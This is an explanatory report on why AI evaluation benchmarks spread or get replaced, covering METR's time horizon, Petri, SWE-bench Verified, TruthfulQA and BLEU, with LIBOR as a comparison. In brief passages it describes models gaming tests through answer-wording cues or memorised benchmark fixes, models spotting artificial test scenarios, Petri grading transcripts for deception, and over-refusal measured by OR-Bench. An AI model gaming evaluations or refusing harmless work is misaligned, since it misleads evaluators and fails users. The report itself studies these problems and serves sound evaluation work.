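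Ott and colleagues also provide the best history of how few benchmarks catch on, with results up to mid-2021 for 3,765 general benchmarks, rather than safety tests, in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. Among language datasets, the most popular 10% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and in computer vision the most popular 5% did. Their database held only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned probably had more users than it shows.

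Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with four of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets were also used for more kinds of task, but that may be a result of their popularity, since researchers find new uses for data they already have. Being part of a competition made no detectable difference.

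The comparison is more informative than a list of successes because it includes datasets that didn't become popular. Only about a fifth of all the datasets did. The figures therefore imply that about 40% of datasets from leading institutions became popular, compared with about 15% of the rest. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they suggest that a prominent backer helps a lot and that most datasets still fail to spread even with one.

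### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is one of the most successful recent measures. The non-profit METR introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is a capability test, mostly of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, but people often cite it in arguments about safety.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, explains that it fits a logistic curve to predict success from the human time. Such a curve has the form

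*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 33% for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person.

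The first chart showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, and it spread quickly. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that it was popular with forecasters and had reached the *Financial Times*. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) says that optimists use it to claim that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety use it as evidence of coming disaster, and chief executives are changing their strategies. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on the risks of advanced AI.

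These people adopted METR's results and left the testing to METR. Building the tasks and timing people on them was very expensive, and evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. A forecaster can use the chart without doing any of this work. No developer had to report the new test before its rivals did, so METR avoided the tipping point that can keep developers on an old test. METR also tested models going back to 2019, so its measure already covered six years when it was published.

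Measuring in hours of work also helped, because anyone can imagine two hours of work but few people know what a benchmark score of 62% means. METR kept the method simple partly for this reason. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors accepts that a more flexible curve would estimate the 80% horizon better, but gives ease of understanding as one of several reasons for not using one.

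### What was already known to be wrong with it

Critics pointed out several weaknesses in the chart while it was spreading. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The METR note put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

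The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR overestimates how long humans take on every task by the same factor, each horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

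An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. If METR overestimated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, so that each true doubling in length appeared as 1.2 doublings, a true doubling time of six months would appear to be five. METR acknowledges in its note that this kind of error could have distorted its picture of progress in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human baseline.

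Equal steps on the chart may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

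### After the 16-hour warning

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An update in January had enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 of those tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The time horizon is the task length at which an agent's fitted success rate falls to 50%. Once an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond them and has to be extrapolated.

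People kept using the chart. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* still included the values in June. In November, Naam criticised extrapolations from METR's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and wrote that influential forecasts had AI systems completing, as early as 2027, tasks that take people years.

Keeping the chart was reasonable for some purposes. METR's warning did not apply to the values for weaker models, and a new model that reached the limit could clearly do most of the tasks. Extrapolating from the chart to year-long projects is much harder to defend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam sees such figures as evidence that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. The tasks differ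 and the estimates are OpenAI's own, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. Still, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks may have a horizon of only a few hours on a company's ordinary research.

METR repaired its own test. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Unlike most developers of safety benchmarks, METR had a famous chart to maintain, and testing AI systems is its main business.

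### AILuminate, Inspect and Petri

AILuminate also has a prominent backer, MLCommons. Buyers get a single grade that they can use without knowing anything about prompts or graders. But the main test prompts are confidential, so a developer that wants an official grade has to let MLCommons run the test. Some of the test's weaknesses are public. For example, its grades don't account for inaccurate medical advice.

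There is little public evidence of how many buyers or developers rely on AILuminate's grades. Support from an industry body doesn't show how many do, because a company may join the body to influence a standard, or just to keep up with it, without using the grades. The safest conclusion is that AILuminate shows how a test can gain institutional support, which may not lead to wide use.

A researcher who builds a test has to connect it to different models, run it many times, record the answers and score them. Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, provides shared code for this, and METR wrote in its note that Inspect has made the trade-offs in building benchmarks easier. METR switched to Inspect from its own software when it expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, and reported that the switch explained only a small part of the change in its estimates.

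Shared software could also prevent some of the incompatible repairs that Chu and colleagues found, but it doesn't make a test valid. A benchmark with wrong labels runs as smoothly as a good one. Researchers have also adapted many existing benchmarks for Inspect, so the software makes it easier to keep using old tests as well as to try new ones.

Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, plays it out in a long conversation with the model under test, inventing users and tools. Another model grades the transcript for behaviour such as deception. A researcher can try a new idea in minutes, without building a test environment by hand. Petri runs on Inspect, so people who already use that software have little to install.

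Petri's weaknesses were clear from the start. The model under test may detect that the situation is artificial, and the grading model makes mistakes. Teams also can't compare their scores if they use different instructions, auditors or graders. Petri is therefore better suited to finding problems than to ranking models, unless everyone agrees to use the same instructions, auditor and grader.

A team benefits from using Inspect or Petri even if nobody else does, which gives these tools an advantage over an ordinary benchmark. In the example of ten developers choosing between two tests, most of the value came from being able to compare results. A tool that saves a week of programming is useful without any comparison, so it can spread one user at a time.

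### A good test that developers left out

Well-made safety tests that few people use are hard to find because they attract little attention. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, is a partial example. It did well when Desai and colleagues checked it against capability tests, but none of the commercial releases they examined included OR-Bench results, while OpenAI and Anthropic still reported results on BBQ.

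OR-Bench is only a partial example because passing one check doesn't make it valid for every use, and academics may use it even if developers don't. Developers may also have had private tests for refusals of ordinary requests, which they have good reason to measure because these refusals annoy paying customers. Still, OR-Bench would have been more likely than BBQ to appear in release announcements if validity were enough to get a test included.

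### A new metric that needs its rivals' cooperation

A proposal from November 2026 shows how much harder adoption is when several companies must act together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers publish their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards, as Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, recounts. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*th token a probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is

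exp(−(1/*N*) × Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

A lower number means better prediction. Developers already track this during training, so calculating it would take little extra work. OpenAI published its own figures first.

But models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (−Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) of 2,600. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and has a perplexity of e², or 7.4. The other divides it into 1,000 and has a perplexity of 13.5. Developers could avoid this discrepancy by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to agree on a text that none of their models had trained on.

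Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after its initial training. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, although the newer model was far more capable. METR could test everyone's models itself, but measuring perplexity requires versions from before chat training, which outsiders usually can't get. Each developer would have to publish its own scores, and may prefer to wait until its rivals do.

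### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied how farmers, doctors and others take up new practices. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), he named five attributes that help an innovation spread: an advantage over what people use now, compatibility with their habits and needs, simplicity, the chance to try it on a small scale, and results that others can see. Adoption depends on how potential users perceive these attributes, so a test can spread because it looks better than its rivals.

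| Attribute | Time horizon | AILuminate | Inspect | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | A familiar unit and a long trend | One grade for buyers | Less programming | Many new scenarios quickly |
| Compatibility | Suits people who already make forecasts | Familiar prompts and scores | Runs existing tests | Runs on Inspect |
| Simplicity | Simple result, complicated method | Simple grade, complicated grading | Requires programming | Plain instructions, long transcripts |
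| Easy to try | Readers can use it at once, but few could repeat it | A sample of prompts is public | Free | Free, but running the models costs money |
| Visible results | A widely shared chart | Published grades | Mostly hidden from readers | Scores and example conversations |

The time horizon fits Rogers's account well, and the two free tools fit most of it. But such attributes are easy to find in a method after it has succeeded. OR-Bench also has a simple score and a familiar prompt-and-answer format, and anyone can try it, yet the developers in Desai and colleagues' sample did not report it. Rogers warned that researchers in his field mostly studied innovations that had spread, which made adoption look more natural than it was.

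The factor with the broadest support is that a method takes little money or effort to use. The evidence comes from METR's chart, both free tools and, more weakly, Chu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks with and without working code. Prominent backing also recurs, but these cases exaggerate its importance because outsiders mainly hear about projects by organizations like METR, Anthropic and the UK government. Ott and colleagues' comparison, which includes failures, suggests that backing plays a smaller role. An easily understood result clearly helped the time horizon, but AILuminate also gives a simple grade and is not as well known.

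### Does anything reward validity?

If realism helps a test get adopted, valid tests would have some advantage. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) attributes the success of the programming test SWE-bench to its use of real problems that programmers had reported on the website GitHub. Someone who builds software can see why solving them would be useful. But realism is only one part of validity, since a realistic problem can still have a faulty scoring rule. The paper also gives no data to show that realism caused the test to spread.

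Safety tests have more trouble attracting users this way. A programmer can try a model on a real bug and see within an hour whether it helps, but few users see the rare answers that a safety test is meant to predict. If users can't see that one test predicts harm better than another, the better test's greater validity isn't an advantage in Rogers's sense.

People seem to pay more attention to a test's validity after it has spread, provided outsiders can examine it. METR published data from its evaluations, and people had a reason to study them because the chart was famous. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could then work out which of the chart's conclusions were robust. AILuminate's confidential prompts protect it from contamination but make this kind of outside check much harder. Popularity is therefore better evidence of validity for an open test than for a closed one, because more people have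 had a reason and an opportunity to find its mistakes.

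## How have established tests been replaced?

A new test can become popular while people go on using the old one. Researchers and regulators have thoroughly documented four attempts to replace a well-known measure: a machine translation metric, a coding benchmark, a truthfulness test and an interest rate. Only the interest rate went out of use completely, which took about fifteen years and a regulator willing to set an end date.

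### Machine translation and BLEU

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, scores a machine's translation by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in translations by people. Human ratings were slow and expensive, whereas BLEU let researchers check every small change to a system. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the machine's sequences that match a human translation (*p*₁ to *p*₄) and combines them as

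BLEU = *B* × exp(¼(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃ + ln *p*₄)).

*B* penalises translations that are too short. If the machine's output has *c* words and the human reference has *r*, *B* is 1 when *c* is larger than *r* and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works through a garbled machine translation of a sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami. The translation has 18 words, counting punctuation marks. Fifteen of them match one of four human translations, as do 10 of its 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. One of the human translations is also 18 words long, so the brevity penalty *B* is 1 and the BLEU score is about 0.42.

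Anyone can cut this sentence between each pair of adjacent words that doesn't match the human translations, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matches. There are eight pieces, so at least 40,320 versions score about the same, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the human translations, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" wouldn't lower the score.

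Real systems don't shuffle their sentences, so this alone doesn't show that BLEU misleads people in practice. Better evidence came from a 2005 NIST contest, in which the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped that system by choosing between possible phrases and editing the result. The other six entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted were fully automatic statistical systems, most of them tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in how much meaning the judges thought each system had preserved, but this fell to 14% when the human-assisted entry was included.

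One entry out of seven is weak evidence, so they also compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system trained on just enough data to score slightly higher on BLEU. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score suggested.

Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU was still suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind, but not for comparing different kinds. They also suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped for failing to raise BLEU scores. A flawed test can lead researchers to drop useful ideas, and its scores don't show that loss.

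Most machine translation researchers kept using BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human ratings. In 2019 and 2020, the share relying on BLEU alone was 82.1%. Other researchers had meanwhile proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences studied, apart from the papers introducing them.

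They suspect that researchers kept BLEU because it allowed comparisons with earlier work and because differences in BLEU scores felt familiar. Reviewers also pressured researchers to keep using it. In 2017, one reviewer was suspicious of a paper simply because it reported a rival metric, METEOR, but not BLEU.

These are the reasons one would expect from a network effect, but many of the scores were not comparable. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the older systems. BLEU scores depend on choices in preparing the text, such as whether to keep capital letters and how to separate punctuation from words. When Marie and colleagues applied several common choices to one system's Chinese-to-English translations, the score ranged from 36.6 to 39.5.

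That gap is larger than many of the differences researchers report as progress. In a 2020 contest for Japanese-to-English translation, the top system on BLEU led by 1.1 points, but the second-place system did better on another metric, chrF, and with human judges. SacreBLEU, a free program from 2018, calculates BLEU in a standard way, but not everyone who copied scores used it. Researchers were therefore accepting a poor metric so that they could compare results, even though they often couldn't make those comparisons.

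### What made better metrics possible

Since 2008, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, have run a contest for metrics. Every metric scores the same translations, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well they agree with human ratings. A new metric can therefore do well without agreeing with BLEU, the established metric.

However, the human ratings turned out to be unreliable too. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators re-rate translations from the 2020 contest by marking every error they found. A major error added 5 points to the score, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a completely garbled passage 25, so lower totals were better.

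The professionals' rankings differed sharply from the contest's. For Chinese to English, the contest's crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of the nine entries with ratings. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation, while one company's system fell from second place to ninth. For English to German, a mix of researchers and translators had ranked a human paraphrase last of ten. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation.

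The professionals could also be wrong, but they worked more carefully. They compared each translated passage with the original text and had to point to each error, while the crowd workers compared it with a human translation and gave it a single score. The professionals also consistently preferred the human translations, as one would expect if the machines were still worse. Almost all the automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did, so earlier contests may have marked down good metrics for disagreeing with poor ratings.

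Better ratings are expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. Only a few organisations can regularly pay for that many, but anyone can use the ratings they publish to check a new metric.

The professionals' ratings became the standard for the metrics contest. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", reported that BLEU came last of 13 metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. Neural metrics, which are language models trained to predict human ratings, ranked highest. They can give a high score to a good paraphrase even when it shares few words with the reference.

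Google and the translation company Unbabel paid for the ratings, and their staff helped run the contest and built the leading metrics. This conflict of interest is milder than it sounds, because human raters don't see the metrics' scores and the organisers calculated the results with public software, so outsiders can check the ranking. The conflict is more serious in the choice of languages and translations.

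Researchers were still using BLEU widely in the early 2020s. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, counted the metrics in 345 papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them (98.8%), the same share as in the previous decade. COMET, the most popular neural metric, appeared in 10.4%. The count can't show how researchers reacted to the contest's 2022 verdict, because COMET was new in 2020 and most of these papers came out before the verdict.

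Some researchers also have a good reason to keep BLEU. Neural metrics learn from examples, and they have improved mostly on the hundred or so languages with the most text. Nearly 7,000 languages lack even the data needed to train a translation system. BLEU only needs a human translation to compare with, so it can still be the best available metric for a language missing from COMET's training data.

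Cavalin and colleagues propose keeping BLEU but averaging the scores of individual sentences. Researchers normally add up the matches across a whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight. Suppose one sentence has 10 matches out of 40 words and another has 9 out of 10. Adding them up gives 19 out of 50, or 38%, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives 57.5%. They report that the average agrees much better with human ratings.

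The repair needs independent checking, because one of their results looks wrong. They also calculated ordinary BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and averaged the scores. The result should nearly match ordinary BLEU on the original set, but across all the systems the two averages were 0.43 and 0.29. The count of papers doesn't depend on this calculation.

By 2026, translation researchers seem to still use BLEU but no longer rely on it alone. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a 2026 thesis, uses BLEU alongside COMET and states that virtually every paper in the field used BLEU as its main metric "until recently". Human judgement, which exposed BLEU's weaknesses, is still uncommon. *Pearmut* (2026) classified 108 translation papers from three conferences in 2025 and found that 81 needed human evaluation, but only 26 of those had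 any.

BLEU is still in use twenty years after the 2006 critique because nobody can stop people from using it. Anyone can calculate it for free, and conference organizers can at most ask authors to report a better metric as well.

### SWE-bench Verified and its short-lived successor

A company can stop using a test much faster than a research field can. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had created less than two years earlier.

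The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code but not the tests. A fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Some correct fixes failed the tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 and called them SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon began to report their scores on it when they launched models.

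Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who picks another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

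The 59.4% applies only to hard problems, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. If correct fixes fail on all 82, a model can score above 83.6% only by guessing the missing details or remembering them. The best score was already within three points of that limit.

OpenAI had good evidence that models had seen parts of the test, though it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them the model's reasoning mentioned a later version of the software that contains the missing detail. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the official fix or specific details for at least some problems.

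OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro scores instead. It argued for the new test mainly on the grounds that its questioning had found less contamination there, which is little evidence of whether the tests accept correct fixes. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro as well. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks had problems serious enough to break them.

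By these figures, Pro may have been worse than Verified, the test it replaced. The comparison is inexact because the February audit did not cover 362 of Verified's 500 problems, and some of those are probably flawed too. Still, a similar audit of Pro before February might have kept developers from switching to a test that its main supporter would abandon within five months.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has a reason to discredit one on which its rivals do well. It did publish evidence against its own model, which counts in its favour. However, it examined only problems that one of its models had trouble solving. An audit like this can find tests that reject good fixes, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad ones, because models pass those. To find both, the engineers would also have to check a random sample of the problems that models appear to solve.

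Developers increasingly help write the tests used to evaluate their own models. Baack and colleagues found that, among authors of the benchmarks that appeared in launch announcements in 2025, 43.9% were affiliated with industry and 39.0% with academia. For benchmarks published that year, the industry share was 49.3%. People inside these companies often know best where a test fails, so excluding them would be a mistake, but someone without a competing model needs to check their findings.

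Epoch AI, a research organisation that doesn't compete on benchmarks, repaired its own test, FrontierMath, instead of abandoning it. Epoch built this set of very hard mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI. On 12 June 2026, it published a corrected version after addressing errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest group shrank from 50 problems to 43.

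Repairing a test keeps its subject and most of its users, but new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone runs the older models again. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, none of them among the seven that disappeared. Its score would rise from 40% to 47% without any change to the model. Readers can at least see from the label "v2" that they shouldn't compare the two figures. Repair also works better for some flaws than others. Epoch could correct a wrong answer, but OpenAI could not undo models' earlier exposure to a bug fix.

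Rerunning older models on the new benchmark is the simplest way to link it to the old one, as long as those models are still available. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that replacing a benchmark is cheaper than replacing a training dataset, because a model doesn't have to be retrained to take a new test.

### TruthfulQA

Of the four cases, TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test that its own makers replaced. Lin, Hilton and Evans published it in 2021 to measure whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions, such as whether a person who cracks their knuckles will get arthritis. A model either writes its own answer, which a person or another model grades, or chooses from a list. Many people used the multiple-choice version because it costs little to run and needs no grader.

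In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules about the wording of the test's answer options could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without using the question. Random guessing would get less than a quarter right. A model could therefore score well by noticing how the test's writers tended to word true and false answers.

This proves that a model can score high without being truthful, but it doesn't prove that real models had used the trick. One way to find out is to compare models on a version of the test without the cues.

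The test's creators released such a version the same month. Each question now has two options, one true and one false, written to remove the cues. They recommended it over the earlier lists but reported that most models performed similarly on both, so they considered the old results still valid. Running the same models on both versions is a sensible way to link them, but the comparison only covers the models they tried. A developer could still train a later model that exploits the old cues.

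The correction left a different problem untouched, because TruthfulQA scores also rise with general ability, as Ren and colleagues had found.

Many users had also stopped using TruthfulQA before it was repaired. OpenAI reported TruthfulQA results for GPT-4 in 2023, but its system cards for o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025 used two of its own tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, dropped TruthfulQA from its public leaderboard in a June 2024 redesign. These changes came before Turner and Kurzeja published or within a few months afterward, so the loophole can't explain most of them.

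Rival tests also measure different things. SimpleQA tests short facts, such as a date or a name, and records whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. A model could do well on it and still repeat a popular health myth. When developers replaced TruthfulQA with SimpleQA, the heading in the system card could stay much the same even though the subject had changed. Academic papers and free testing software can also keep old tests in circulation, since their creators can't withdraw files that other people have already copied.

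### How regulators ended LIBOR

LIBOR was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other in London. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted its own estimate. The administrator dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. By the mid-2010s, mortgages, financial derivatives and other contracts with a total face value of about $200 trillion referred to the dollar version.

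A bank didn't need to have borrowed at the rate it submitted, so it could skew its estimate. In April 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that bankers suspected some rivals of submitting low figures to look healthier than they were. In 2012, British and American regulators fined Barclays for manipulating the rate, and later fined other banks. Some traders had also asked colleagues to move the figure up or down to increase their profits.

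The first response to LIBOR's flaws was to repair it. A British government review in 2012, led by Martin Wheatley, concluded that too many contracts depended on the rate to abolish it quickly. It recommended regulating LIBOR and tying banks' submissions to real transactions. But banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure, so better supervision couldn't supply the missing data. Similarly, more careful grading won't fix a safety benchmark whose prompts no longer resemble what users ask.

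In 2014, the US Federal Reserve brought together a committee of banks and other large users to find an alternative. In June 2017, the committee chose SOFR, which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing it in April 2018, calculating it from a very large number of real loans.

SOFR was a better rate than LIBOR, but that was not enough to make people switch. Anyone who switched before others would have had fewer people to trade with, much like a developer who switches tests before its rivals. That changed in July 2017, when Andrew Bailey, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, announced that after 2021 his agency would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit the estimates used to calculate LIBOR. Everyone could then expect LIBOR to disappear and knew that everyone else expected it too.

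The date still slipped for the main dollar versions of LIBOR. In March 2021, the agency announced that these would last until 30 June 2023, while most versions would end in December 2021. American regulators told banks to stop using dollar LIBOR in new contracts by the end of 2021. The extra 18 months let many older contracts run out, so fewer had to be converted.

The remaining contracts needed a conversion rule. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because its loans last one night and have government bonds behind them. Simply swapping the rates would have taken money from lenders and given it to borrowers. The standard rule was therefore

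replacement rate = compounded SOFR + *m*,

where *m* is the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, *m* was 0.26161 percentage points. If SOFR compounded to 5.00% over the three months, the borrower paid about 5.26%. In 2022, Congress passed a law that supplied a replacement for contracts that had no workable one of their own. Regulators also let the administrator publish an artificial version of some dollar rates until September 2024, for contracts that were hard to change.

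Using a median over five years made it hard for anyone to profit by moving the rates on a particular day, but it preserved only the typical difference between LIBOR and SOFR. LIBOR, though a poor measure of bank risk, tended to rise well above SOFR in a banking crisis because lenders feared that banks would fail. SOFR hardly measures that risk, and adding a fixed margin doesn't reproduce the rise. Some American banks objected that the replacement would leave them with less income just when their own borrowing became more expensive.

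They accepted that loss because they needed a rate that nobody could easily manipulate and that would still exist in ten years. LIBOR is therefore a good example of how to end a measure, but not of how to find a more valid measure of the same thing.

### What made replacement possible

| | BLEU | SWE-bench Verified | TruthfulQA | Dollar LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of the flaw | 2006 | February 2026 audit | January 2025 for the cues in the lists | 2008 |
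| Successor | COMET and other neural metrics | SWE-bench Pro, for five months | A two-option version, though some users chose other tests | SOFR |
| Who could end the old test | Nobody | Nobody, though OpenAI could stop reporting it | Nobody, though its authors could recommend another version | The British regulator |
| Link between old and new results | Yearly contests with all metrics on the same translations | New runs of older models | The authors' runs of both versions | SOFR plus a fixed margin |
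| Time taken | Still in use after 20 years | OpenAI stopped at once | New version within a month, with no end date for the old one | 15 years, including six after the regulator's first warning |

These four cases suggest that publishing a flaw is rarely enough to get a measure replaced. Callison-Burch and colleagues described BLEU's weaknesses clearly in 2006, but researchers didn't have strong alternatives for many languages until they could train neural metrics. Bankers' doubts about LIBOR were public nine years before its users chose a replacement for the dollar version. All four cases drew unusual attention, however, and they are too few to show how often replacements succeed.

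A successor also needs testing before people depend on it. Regulators had more than five years of published SOFR figures before the main dollar rates ended, and WMT's organisers tested new metrics every year. SWE-bench Pro had received much less scrutiny when OpenAI recommended it. A quick replacement can therefore be a bad sign if it means users have swapped a test with known flaws for one with unknown flaws.

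Most translation researchers agreed that a skilled translator's judgement should outrank BLEU, even though they argued about who should rate translations and how. Safety testers mostly lack such a shared criterion. On suicide and self-harm, even three psychiatrists using the same rubric could not agree on which answers were safe. Safety testers are closer to having a shared criterion on narrower questions, such as whether a piece of code contains a known vulnerability, so tests should be easier to replace there.

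AI safety testing also has nobody who can end a public test. San Joaquin and colleagues note that no regulation requires anyone to reassess whether benchmarks are still valid, and that developers have little reason to retire the ones that make their models look good. The EU's AI Office could reject a particular test as evidence under the AI Act, but it can't stop people from running the test and advertising the score. The British regulator had far more control over LIBOR, because the rate depended on an administrator it supervised and on banks that were reluctant to keep submitting estimates. A benchmark is a set of files that people can keep using after its creators have given up on it.

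A fixed end date would also achieve less for most safety tests than it did for LIBOR. Traders had to switch together because they all used the same rate. AI developers use many different tests, and Baack and colleagues found that very few appeared widely even in 2025 launch announcements. A developer can therefore drop most safety tests without waiting for others if it is willing to explain the gap in its results.

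Converting old scores would be riskier than converting interest rates. Suppose a new safety test finds more unsafe answers than the old one in each of five models, by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 percentage points. A rule like LIBOR's would add the median, 3 points, to every old score. The converted scores would be within two points of the new ones for four models, but would understate the unsafe rate by seven points for the fifth, whose failures the old test missed most. Developers and regulators would do better to retest the models that people still use and leave the other old scores unconverted.

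## Can the retirement of tests be planned in advance?

Before any developer has a good score to protect, the people who build a test could decide when to retire it. They might choose a fixed date, or the point when the leading models score too much alike for the test to separate them. Such rules are useful prompts to review a test, but they are unreliable as automatic triggers and can retire a safety test that still works.

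### How many tests are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. Nearly all of them test capability, but the set includes TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on risk categories from regulations and policies. On the paper's own index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

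Older benchmarks in the study were more often saturated, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference either, but only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

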